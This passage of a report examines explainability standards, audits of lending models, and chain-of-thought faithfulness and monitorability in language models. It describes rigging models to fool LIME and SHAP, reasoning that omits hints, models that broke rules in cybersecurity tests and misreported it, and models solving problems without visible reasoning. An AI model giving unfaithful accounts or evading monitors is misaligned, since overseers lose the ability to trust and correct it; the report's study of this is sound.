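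A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a manual for loan officers would be enough. Winfield and colleagues consider a bare claim of compliance misleading and want assessors to report the level reached for each group.

### What ISO and IEC define

ISO and IEC published TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, in September 2025. It is a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses for subjects that are still developing and may later get a full international standard. It offers guidance on choosing explanation methods at each stage of a system's life, partly to help organisations comply with regulation. It covers the objectives of developers, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", so it includes the refused applicant more clearly than the IEEE standard does.

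TS 6254 defines explainability as the property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. In the final draft, which ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025, an explanation can express either of two kinds of reason. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification is information "sufficient to choose a given decision", without any assumption about what affected it. Górski uses "justification" differently, for a defence of the decision.

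Suppose a complex model rejects a woman's application mainly because of her sex, but her irregular income alone would have been enough for a refusal. A letter mentioning only her income would be a justification as the draft defines it, and so would count as an explanation.

The draft also defines behavioural accuracy as how well the outcomes people expect from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. On the three possible changes to the refused applicant's data, the attribution of −40 and 0 scores two out of three. The definition sets no minimum score for an acceptable explanation.

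High behavioural accuracy does not guarantee faithfulness either. The substitute model in Rudin's example, which has a rule about race, could score well on this measure because the measure compares only decisions, not the processes that produced them.

TS 6254 offers guidance, so a lender cannot really pass or fail it. The lender could say it used the document to choose its explanation method, but this would not show that the refusal letter was correct. The full text costs 204 Swiss francs (ISO/IEC, 2025), and the free preview stops after the definition of explainability. The foreword names the responsible subcommittee, SC 42, but not its members. The draft lists ANSI, the American standards body, as the secretariat.

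### A certificate for the organisation

A lender that wants a certificate can turn to ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management standard, so an outside certifier checks whether the organisation has processes for governing its AI and follows them. The certifier might ask for the lender's policy on refusal letters, the name of the person responsible, the impact assessment and the notes from the last review. All of these could be in order even if every letter left out the payment record, because the certificate covers how the lender manages AI, not the explanations themselves. A certified lender should at least have a way to correct the letters once somebody notices the problem.

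Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) point out in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess the impact of their AI, but that there is little guidance on turning words such as "fairness" into measurable criteria. They work for Eticas, an AI auditing company, so they have an interest in supplying those criteria. The gap is common. According to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), few resources for evaluating AI cover both how a system is built and used and what outcomes it produces.

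### Singapore's AI Verify

In 2019 Singapore introduced the Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide that asked companies to make AI-assisted decisions explainable, transparent and fair. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* describes the country's regulatory approach as "light-touch". In May 2022 two government agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the data protection regulator, launched AI Verify to help companies demonstrate that they followed such principles.

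The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Standard Chartered among the companies the agencies consulted. The software has been open source since June 2023. The current version of the framework, from 29 May 2025, also covers generative AI.

The framework has 11 principles. For each one, it describes the desired outcomes, the steps towards them and the documents that would prove a company had taken those steps. The company answers yes, no or not applicable to each process check. Software tests supplement the checks for the principles of explainability, fairness and robustness.

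Explainability accounts for only one of the 106 checks in the AI Verify Foundation's online checklist. AI Verify asks companies to prefer interpretable models and, if they choose a less explainable one, to document their reasons, the risks and the trade-offs. It also asks them to run a software test that measures how much each input contributes to the model's output, but this applies only to traditional AI, and for a language model they only have to supply documents. The check that comes closest to covering the refusal letter is under transparency, where a company has to show that it tells people which factors led to a decision.

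### What the explainability test computes

The test uses SHAP. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *SHAP Toolbox*, the user supplies "background" data as reference cases and chooses how many to draw, for example 25. By default, the software calculates SHAP values for a sample of people and charts the average size of each input's contribution, regardless of whether it raised or lowered the output. It can also explain the output for one person, whom it picks at random. To test a particular refusal, a lender might have to upload a file containing only that applicant.

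Take the 100 applicants from the American example. If the software explained all 100 scores, the average shares would depend on the background data.

| Background data | Income | Payment record |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 applicants | 26.8 | 12.4 |
| The 30 approved applicants | 35 | 9 |
| The 10 applicants with only a regular income | 29 | 35 |

Income ranks first with either of the first two backgrounds, and the payment record ranks first with the third. Even with all 100 applicants as the background, which seems the most natural choice, the chart would be a poor guide to the refused applicant's case. Income matters more than twice as much as the payment record on average, but with the same background data the payment record ranks first for this applicant, as in the American comparison.

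The software needs no access to the lending formula, because it only sends inputs to the model and records the outputs. The AI Verify Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline* lists options that include uploading a model built with common machine-learning software, such as scikit-learn, XGBoost or PyTorch, or connecting any model through an online interface. The lender could therefore test a model that the software company kept secret, as long as the company let the lender connect to it. Most options accept only tables of data, though some uploaded models can use images. Each model and test file can be up to 4 GB, according to the foundation's *FAQs*. Generative AI has a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot.

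Users of the current toolkit can run each test separately and reuse the results in different reports. This is convenient, but a company that tests itself could also try several sets of background data and publish the chart it liked best.

### Reading an AI Verify report

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) describes a fictional company with a credit-risk model. Its summary lists three out of three technical tests as "successfully run", which means only that the software finished them. In the robustness test, the model was right 50% of the time, and 26% after the software altered the data. The report warns that the model may not be robust and notes that the company has not documented why it chose a less explainable model.

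The explainability chart in the sample report has eight inputs, including age, gender and race. The advice beneath it is to consider sharing these factors with stakeholders, or to group them into broader, "non-sensitive" categories if sharing them would reveal confidential information. The advice does not address why a credit model uses race, and the sample's fairness test covers only gender. A company that followed the advice could put race into a category called "personal details", and applicants would not learn that the model used it.

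The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that there is "no pass or fail", so the lender could not pass AI Verify. A completed report would show that someone had run SHAP on the model and which documents the lender claimed to have, but not whether the refusal letters matched the model's decisions.

Evidence from companies that have used AI Verify is limited. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA began a pilot that paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations using generative AI. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the pilot contributed to a voluntary starter kit for testing, and quotes a warning that the technology is "not good enough for us to blindly trust". The SHAP test is for traditional AI, so the pilot could not show how well that test works in practice.

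The foundation also asks companies to describe on a form their experience of AI Verify, including any challenges and how it helps them demonstrate trustworthy AI. The answers are likely to be favourable, and they come from the companies running the tests rather than the people their models assess.

### Whether it is too early for a pass mark

A lender could reach an IEEE level, hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and publish an AI Verify report while still sending applicants unfaithful explanations. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) attributes part of the problem to definitions. It compares four published definitions of an explanation. All four depend on whether the explanation helps people understand something, and none expressly requires it to be correct. The paper proposes adding correctness to the definition, in the hope of making systems easier to certify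 and audit. If IEEE adopted this change, a false answer from the "why" button would not count as an explanation and could not earn level 3.

Standards writers reply that it is too early to be so strict. Winfield and colleagues found it hard to judge what was practical to require, either in 2021 or during the life of the standard, because the field was so young. The drafters also disagreed about whether systems should explain themselves or only provide a log, because an explanation is an interpretation and can introduce its own errors. According to AI Verify, it may be impossible to explain how a black-box model reached a particular output, and users should refine their metrics and thresholds as better methods become available.

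The FinRegLab study is a good argument against requiring one method or one faithfulness score for every certificate. Even the better SHAP tools in the study often disagreed, and nobody knew the true reasons for the models' decisions, so a standards committee would have had no sound basis for choosing between the tools.

Some other AI risks are easier to grade than poor explainability. Galdon Clavell and colleagues used published test results to grade GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on how often it revealed email addresses that someone had entered. It revealed them in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no examples of such a leak, 51% with one example and 84% with three, so it received an E, the lowest grade. Anyone can check whether an address appears in the output, but most explanations have no agreed right answer to check against.

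Counterfactual explanations are an exception, because a tester can enter the stated changes and see whether the model then approves the application. AI Verify already connects to the model, so it could run this check on a sample of letters. IEEE could require the answers at level 3 to be consistent with those at level 4. If the "why" button gave income as the reason for a refusal, the software would also have to show whether a regular income alone would reverse it. Neither change requires a breakthrough in explanation methods. The check would catch the letter that omits the payment record if that letter implied that a job would be enough. It could miss a letter that gave a true counterfactual but left out the applicant's sex.

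## Auditing a system through its explanations

An assessor who uses the IEEE levels or AI Verify usually examines a finished system, when changes are expensive. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a process for auditing a system while a company is still building it. Researchers from Google and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of which Google is a partner, developed the process by borrowing from aviation, medical devices and finance. A dedicated team of the company's own employees checks the system against the company's declared principles, such as transparency or fairness.

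### Five stages of an internal audit

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the system's purpose and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them, start a list of possible failures | Stakeholder map, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the existing documentation and note what is missing | Checklist, model card, datasheet |
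| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs | Repair plan, design history file, summary report |

A model card describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains and how it was collected.

Raji and colleagues imagine a consultancy with two clients, one that wants a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles and one that wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. For the booth, the auditors find that over three-quarters of the people in the training photos are 45 or younger, and the engineers might retrain the model on more varied faces. Mistakes by the second tool could lead to a family being separated or a child being left in danger, so the company might cancel the project. An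 audit after launch would be too late to prevent the first mistakes.

In the loan example, interviews at the mapping stage might reveal that P = 0 covers both newcomers and people who have missed payments. But Raji and colleagues include no specific test of explanations, so the auditors would have to add "the letter omits a decisive reason" to the list of failures and test for it. They would also have to choose a pass mark. The paper notes that engineers will ask how close to equal performance is close enough, but suggests only that the field could develop thresholds for this.

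The auditors also share their employer's interests, and Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. The documents may still help an outsider later. Verma and colleagues distinguish an audit, the examination itself, from auditability, the system features and owner's records that make an examination possible. For example, a lender could have a well-documented model that nobody has audited.

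According to Verma and colleagues, many developers regard documentation as slow and optional. Explanation software cannot make up for missing records. If the lender did not keep the applicant's R and P, or the version of the model it used, an auditor can explain what today's model would do with today's data, but not why the lender refused the loan last March.

### Explanation tools in AI Act audits

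In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues advise internal auditors to use explanation methods themselves. They expect auditors to need outside experts, which consultancies like their employer, Protiviti, supply.

They recommend checking both the system's design and its operation. In the design check, the auditor looks at whether the system can explain individual results in a way that suits its users. If it can't, they call this a design deficiency, which could be serious enough to stop a launch. In the operational check, the auditor reads the logs of decisions and overrides, checks that human reviewers have the training and authority to intervene, and may add an explanation tool if the organisation has none.

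Damen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts which loans in a German dataset will go bad. It classified 74% of 200 test loans correctly, but 38 of the 59 loans it marked as bad were good. The model gave one loan an 82% chance of going bad, and LIME identified a low current account balance and the borrower's youth as the main reasons. An auditor who saw this would have grounds to ask about age discrimination. The auditor would find the 38 mistakes separately, by comparing predictions with repayments, because LIME could faithfully describe the factors behind each of these predictions without revealing that it was wrong.

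An auditor who runs the explanation tool can choose its settings instead of accepting the lender's. But an auditor who builds such a tool for the organisation is poorly placed to audit that tool later. Damen and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor would then combine two roles, challenging the model and auditing it.

They read the AI Act too broadly in one respect, arguing that every AI system needs a way to explain individual results because anyone can complain to an authority about any system. The right to complain does not include a right to an explanation, which Article 86 grants only for certain high-risk systems. Their claim that the Act does not require internal auditors is better supported. Verma and colleagues write that it does, perhaps because providers must assess their own systems before selling them.

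### Measuring "explainability debt"

An audit of this kind describes a system at one time. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes to measure every week how many of a system's decisions its owner can explain well enough. Pathak, an independent researcher with a provisional patent application on the method, calls the decisions that fall short "explainability debt". Each explanation gets a quality score:

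Q = 0.5 EC + 0.3 CMC + 0.2 TS

- **EC (explanation confidence)** is the share of the variation in the prediction that the eight largest SHAP values cover.
- **CMC (cross-method consistency)** measures whether SHAP and LIME rank the inputs in the same order, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.
- **TS (temporal stability)** measures how similar the explanations for similar decisions are from one week to the next.

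A decision is in debt if no available method gives it a Q of at least 0.75. The Explainability Debt Score is the share of sampled decisions in debt, so a lower score is better.

Pathak reports results from a model that checked 50,000 financial transactions a day for fraud. Staff scored a sample of 500 decisions each week. The debt score rose from 0.11 at launch to 0.23 a year later, when regulatory auditors arrived, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 98%. Pathak concludes that the trend had predicted the failure six months earlier.

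The published figures do not support this. The company's limit was 0.25, so a score of 0.23 was within it. Pathak puts the increase at 0.008 a week, but a rise of 0.12 over 51 weeks is about 0.0024 a week. The score was 0.17 in week 26, so it would have reached the limit in week 36 at Pathak's rate, but around week 59, after the audit, at the lower rate.

The breakdown by transaction size is also inconsistent. Pathak attributes 0.18 of the final score of 0.23 to transactions above $10,000, which made up 12% of the volume. If that means 12% of all transactions, they could have added at most 0.12, even if every one was in debt. The weekly samples deliberately included more of them, about 47% under the stated design. But Pathak reports that 62% of them were in debt, which would add 0.29, more than the whole score. Pathak also writes both that nobody was measuring the quality of explanations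 before the audit and that the company installed TRACE at launch. Because the company is unnamed, outsiders cannot easily check which version is right.

Even with correct figures, the score would not measure faithfulness, because none of its three parts compares an explanation with what the model did. For example, in the case of the refused loan applicant, the lending model has two inputs and does not change, so EC and TS are both 1. LIME ranks income first, and the result then depends on the reference case used for SHAP.

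| Reference case | SHAP share for income | SHAP share for payment record | CMC | Q | In debt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with only a regular income | −40 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | No |
| All 100 applicants in the American example | −19 | −27 | −1 | 0.4 | Yes |

The explanation that leaves out the payment record gets a perfect score, and the one that includes both facts fails.

A company could also improve its score by training its model to score well. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to control during training how much explanation methods disagree about a model. The method is meant to spare users from conflicting explanations, but agreement that a developer has trained into a model is weak evidence that the explanations are right. Pathak accepts that an organisation might improve its debt score without improving its governance, and leaves the problem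 to future work.

Pathak presents the score as evidence of compliance with Article 13 of the AI Act. That article concerns what providers tell deployers, and the EU has postponed it to December 2027. Pathak instead says that it requires explanations of individual decisions on demand and has applied since August 2026.

The weekly sampling is worth keeping, and so is reporting risky categories separately, since an average can hide a serious problem in a small group. Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoided averages for the same reason, grading GPT-4-0314 on its worst result in three tests for leaked email addresses. To test its refusal letters against the model, a lender could sample them each week, enter the changes each letter describes into the model, and report the false letters separately for newcomers.

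### Innocuous explanations for biased models

A model's owner can set it up to mislead an auditor who uses LIME or SHAP. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with models that decided real cases entirely by race or sex. Both methods test a model by giving it altered records, many of which look unlike any real person's. The models treated these records differently from real ones, so the explanations described behaviour that real people never encountered.

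They used data on 6,172 American defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, and kept a tenth of each dataset for testing. The table gives the share of test cases in which the explanation no longer ranked the deciding input first.

| Data | Deciding input | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
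| Loan applicants | Sex | 91% | 85% |

For the loans, the explanations pointed instead to the ratio of repayments to income, which sounds like an ordinary lending criterion. Sovrano and colleagues rated SHAP 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, which seems high given these results.

The deception had limits. In the SHAP experiments, the disguise changed some real decisions, and the disguised loan model agreed with the openly biased one in only 80% of test cases. In the LIME experiments, the two always agreed. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME, so an auditor who ran both tools might have noticed a conflict.

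An auditor could also have caught these models without an explanation tool. A model that decides loans by sex alone gives men and women completely different results, which comparing its real decisions would show at once. Most discrimination is less extreme and so harder to find, but comparing outcomes still doesn't depend on the model's explanations.

Slack and colleagues ran these experiments seven years ago, on the default versions of both tools at the time. *SHLIME* (2025) aims to foil the same attacks and uses the results on defendants as a reference point. A successful defence would make this deception harder, but an owner with something to hide could look for another way to deceive auditors. Pathak still treats manipulation of SHAP as a real risk for audits in 2026.

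### When methods disagree

Explanations can also conflict when nobody is trying to deceive. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

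The researchers then measured disagreement in several ways. Feature agreement is the share of the most important inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also appear in the same position. The two SHAP explanations of the refused loan that ranked income and the payment record in opposite orders have 100% feature agreement but 0% rank agreement.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data about defendants and German loans, and on news articles and images. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 inputs instead of seven. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. Images were a partial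 exception, because LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both divided a picture into the same regions.

Krishna and colleagues asked 25 researchers and practitioners to compare pairs of explanations of the same prediction. When participants thought the two explanations disagreed and one came from SHAP, they chose SHAP's 67% of the time. Their reasons often had little to do with the particular case, such as a method's theory or publication date. Of the 14 people who described how they settle disagreements in their own work, 12 (86%) had no principled way to do so. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb and five did not know what to do. The other two respondents used a measure of faithfulness.

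LIME and SHAP measure different things, so both can be correct and still rank the inputs differently. An auditor therefore cannot use one method to confirm or refute another unless both measure the same thing. The later FinRegLab study of commercial credit tools found much the same disagreement, so the problem is not limited to the software of 2022.

### Explanations between opposing parties

A lender can take advantage of this variety without building a deceptive model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as when a developer is looking for faults in a model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may want to contest the decision, while the lender would prefer an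 explanation that gives no grounds for doing so.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so whoever writes the explanation has to make choices, including the method, its settings and, for some methods, the reference data. The developer can also influence explanations by choosing the model's exact form. To show the effect, the researchers took a model that predicted income from 12 inputs and explained one person's result in four ways, all using published methods. One version of SHAP gave the first input a large share, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked the ninth highest.

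They conclude that post-hoc explanations of single decisions are unsuitable for adversarial settings. They think testing the explanations would not help much, because an auditor could at best confirm that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and an auditor with that much access would usually do better to test the decisions directly. If the public is unwilling to leave any discretion to the lender, the only solution they see is to forbid black-box models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

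This argument is convincing for feature attribution, since the lender can choose a reference case that hides the payment record, but less so for counterfactual explanations. A statement such as "We would have approved you with both" is true or false of the model regardless of who wrote it, although the lender could still choose a true statement about income over a true one about sex. Regulators could reduce this freedom by fixing the method and the reference case in advance, as the American comment on refusal notices partly does, but they could not fix the form of the model. Testing decisions directly is also better suited to finding discrimination across thousands of applicants than to telling one applicant why the lender refused.

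Leonelli (2026) raises a related objection in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. The objection is fair for LIME but less so for exact Shapley values, which are computed from the model's own outputs. Leonelli proposes that experts define the relevant facts and the probabilities connecting them before the system makes any decision, so that an auditor could inspect the reasoning itself. The proposal is for systems built on language models, and how to turn free text into those defined facts is still an unsolved problem.

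### The access each claim needs

According to Raji and colleagues, outside auditors can often see only a model's outputs, while companies protect the model and its training data as trade secrets. Internal auditors can usually see both. How much access an auditor needs depends on what they want to establish.

| Claim about the lender | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| It sent the applicant a letter with reasons | Letters and logs |
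| It approves men and women at similar rates | Logged decisions, and data on applicants' sex |
| "We would have approved you with both" is true | The applicant's logged data, and the ability to run the version of the model that refused the loan |
| Income's share of the refusal was −50 | The same, plus the explanation method and the reference case |
| No hidden input, such as sex, affected the score | The model's code and all the data it receives |
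| The payment record was correct | Evidence from outside the lender, such as bank statements |
| The model does not misjudge newcomers | Training data, and repayment records for newcomers, including some it would have refused |

The auditor needs to test an explanation against the model for only two of these claims, the ones about the counterfactual and income's share. Testing the counterfactual doesn't require explanation software.

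Being able to send inputs to a model and see its outputs is useful but easy to overrate. Slack and colleagues designed their deceptive models on the assumption that customers and regulators would have this access. An auditor has a better chance of finding such a model by rerunning real applications from the logs and checking that the results match the lender's actual decisions. A mismatch could mean that the lender has supplied a different model for the audit. Reading the code would be a more direct check, though an auditor may be able to tell little from the learned numbers in a large neural network.

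Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can eventually demand the source code, but an audit firm gets whatever access its contract provides. Galdon Clavell and colleagues set the depth of access separately for each audit. An audit report should state what access the auditor had, because two lenders could receive the same grade even if one auditor read the code and the other only sent test applications.

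## Language models that write out their own reasons

An auditor can check the lending model by changing R or P and reading the new score. Suppose the lender replaces this model with a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements, payslips and covering letter and writes a recommendation. The auditor no longer has an R or P to change. The input is several thousand words long, and the output is a page of text or, if the lender lets the system work as an agent, a series of actions such as ordering a credit report, emailing the applicant and recording a refusal.

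### Why feature attribution fits poorly

SHAP needs a list of inputs, a reference case and a number to divide among the inputs. A loan file doesn't come with any of these, so someone has to define them first.

If the inputs are single words, their shares can be hard to interpret. Deleting "not" from "has not missed a payment" turns a clean record into a bad one, so "not" may get a large share even though the relevant fact is in the whole phrase. If the inputs are whole documents, the explanation may be only "bank statements", which is too vague for a refusal letter. The reference case is also hard to choose, because a file with sentences missing may not resemble anything an applicant would submit.

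If a language model answers in one word, an attribution method could divide the probability of that word, such as "refuse", among the inputs, but a page of advice has no such number. With an agent, the refusal may depend on an earlier step, such as which credit report it ordered, so an attribution for the last step could miss the cause.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, whereas the points score always gives the same result for the same file. If the lender ran one file through the model 100 times and got 70 refusals and 30 approvals, chance would be part of the explanation for any one refusal.

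A language model can write its own reasons, which seem to avoid these problems but may not match whatever produced the decision. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a user can also ask for reasons afterwards. Afroogh and colleagues call a language model's account of its own output a self-explanation. It costs almost nothing, refers to facts in the file and uses ordinary language, so the lender could paste it into the letter. But the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing in that process guarantees a match with whatever produced the decision.

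### Testing written reasons with hints

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in 2025. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint at an answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

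When a hint led the models to change their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning generally argued for the new answer as if there had been no hint. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Both models also acknowledged hints less often on harder questions.

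An auditor could run the same test on the lender's system by adding a broker's note, "I would turn this one down", to files that the model had approved. If the note changed 100 approvals to refusals, then at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, 75 of the refusal letters would give other reasons and not mention the note. The auditor would not need to know how the model works, because only the note changed, but would need to run each file several times to rule out chance.

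The test checks for only one known influence, and a model that acknowledges the hint may still leave out others. The models tested are also old by now. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that Anthropic's recent internal audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in the more powerful models. They also cite tests of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues, who argue that self-explanations help predict how a model will behave. The 2025 rates therefore do not show that written reasons are worthless. A lender would need to measure the rate for its own model and kind of file.

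Tests that use hints detect only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which a model reaches an answer and then supplies a plausible argument for it. Davies and Bearman describe two others. The model may need to write something to reach the answer, even though the words do not describe the calculation. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. The exact choice of words may also carry information that a reader cannot see, which researchers test for by rewording the reasoning. No single test covers all three kinds, and Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes results from a full set of tests.

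Asking the model afterwards is an unreliable substitute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models on cybersecurity tasks, and some of the models broke the rules. According to The Decoder, these models did not consistently report this when asked, and they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. The tests covered misconduct rather than loan decisions, but a lender that asks its model a month later why it refused an application is relying on the same kind of answer.

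### Answers without visible steps

Written reasoning is most informative when the model cannot reach the answer without it, because the reader then sees at least part of how the model reached that answer. Recent models need to write out their steps less often.

In December 2026 AISI published test results on how far overseers can tell what models are doing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take the student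 about six minutes.

The minutes are estimates of difficulty and depend on the problems used. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on a broader set of tasks and concluded that the task length at which it succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

A loan officer might spend 20 minutes on an ordinary file. A model like this could plausibly decide such a file without writing any steps, though skill at mathematics may not carry over to reading bank statements. If asked, it could still produce a page of reasons, but the decision would not have depended on that page. The lender would therefore have no more reason to trust the page than to trust a loan officer's recollection.

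OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how well models reason without writing and how far they can control what they write when instructed to. Models that predict text better, and those with certain designs, reason better without writing. Further training by trial and error, or on text written by other models, can increase control over the written steps. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

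If they are right, a law could not solve the problem simply by requiring models to write out their reasons, because the ability that makes a model useful to the lender also lets it work without the steps that an explanation would draw on. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) offers some reassurance. It found that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer reasoning was typically more so. A lender could therefore prefer a model that reasons at length. But OpenAI describes the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which came later, as shorter and more often empty or nearly empty (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

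The lender may not be able to read the reasoning anyway. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what suppliers showed their customers in May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text, and several Anthropic models left it out by default. The Stack reports that up to 80% of the summaries were missing when AISI tested Astra on long simulated cybersecurity tasks through the ordinary customer interface. A lender that planned to keep the model's reasoning as its record of each refusal could end up with gaps or another model's paraphrase.

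Developers have reasons for withholding the text. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore propose access for qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government bodies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already read original reasoning from several developers under agreed terms. Such an arrangement could help an authority investigating the lender, but it would not help the applicant.

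### What three frameworks ask for

NIST, the European Commission and Singapore's government have each published a text for these newer systems. All three are voluntary, although the European one helps companies comply with binding duties in the AI Act.

| Text | Explanations of outputs | Records of actions | Documentation of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile (2024) | Suggests methods for the organisation's own use | Suggests recording incidents | Suggests a detailed list |
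| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | None for affected people | Incident reports, and samples from tests | The main demand |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents (2026) | Suggests letting users check an agent's plan and reasoning | The main demand, with limits on what agents may do | Asks for information on what an agent can do |

NIST's profile adapts the AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. Under Measure 2.9, NIST suggests that organisations apply explanation methods and document the results. Its examples include counterfactual prompts, where part of the request is changed and the outputs are compared, and deleting words to see what difference they make. It also suggests recording facts such as the model's design, training data and known limitations. NIST warns that a model may produce made-up logic or citations that appear to justify its answer, and that this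 can lead people to trust a wrong answer. A lender that pasted the model's reasons into its letters to applicants would be ignoring this risk. However, NIST sets no test for the reasons and does not ask anyone to give them to the applicant.

The EU code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the transparency chapter, the provider documents the model for the AI Office and for companies that build products on it. A software company that built the lender's system on such a model could learn the model's capabilities and limits from this documentation, but not why the system refused an applicant.

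The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Companies that sign it must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the report includes five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can form their own view. Five samples could reveal that a model gives confused reasons, but they are too few to measure how often it does so. If 10% of a model's explanations were false, five random samples would include no false explanations 59% of the time. The code mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning only as an example of an emerging safety measure.

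The code is more specific about who is accountable for risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the provider must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This gives the AI Office someone to question. The duty concerns large-scale harm, so a borrower who was refused a loan could not use it to obtain reasons.

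Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, one of the agencies behind AI Verify, published its framework for agents in January 2026. The agency asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and data, require human approval for important or irreversible actions, test agents before release, and monitor and log their actions afterwards. For example, the lender could let an agent order credit reports but require an officer to approve each refusal. The agency also suggests logging the agent's plan and reasoning so that a user can check them. The evidence on faithfulness suggests that the officer should treat that log as a lead to follow up. The user here is the lender's employee, and the applicant has no right to see the log.

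The duties to give reasons in American and European law still apply when a language model makes the decision, and none of these texts replaces them. But the American guidance on bank models excludes generative AI, so an American bank must give applicants reasons with very little supervisory guidance on how to do it.

### Looking inside the model

Because a model's written reasons may be unfaithful, researchers also examine its calculations directly. Mechanistic interpretability aims to identify what a model's internal parts do and how they combine to produce an output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal parts estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its written explanation described the method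 taught at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

This is direct evidence of an unfaithful explanation, obtained without hints. But the technique was far from routine use. The researchers reported that it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a short prompt could take hours to study. They chose simple tasks on a small model. A loan file with thousands of words or an agent that takes dozens of steps would be much harder to study.

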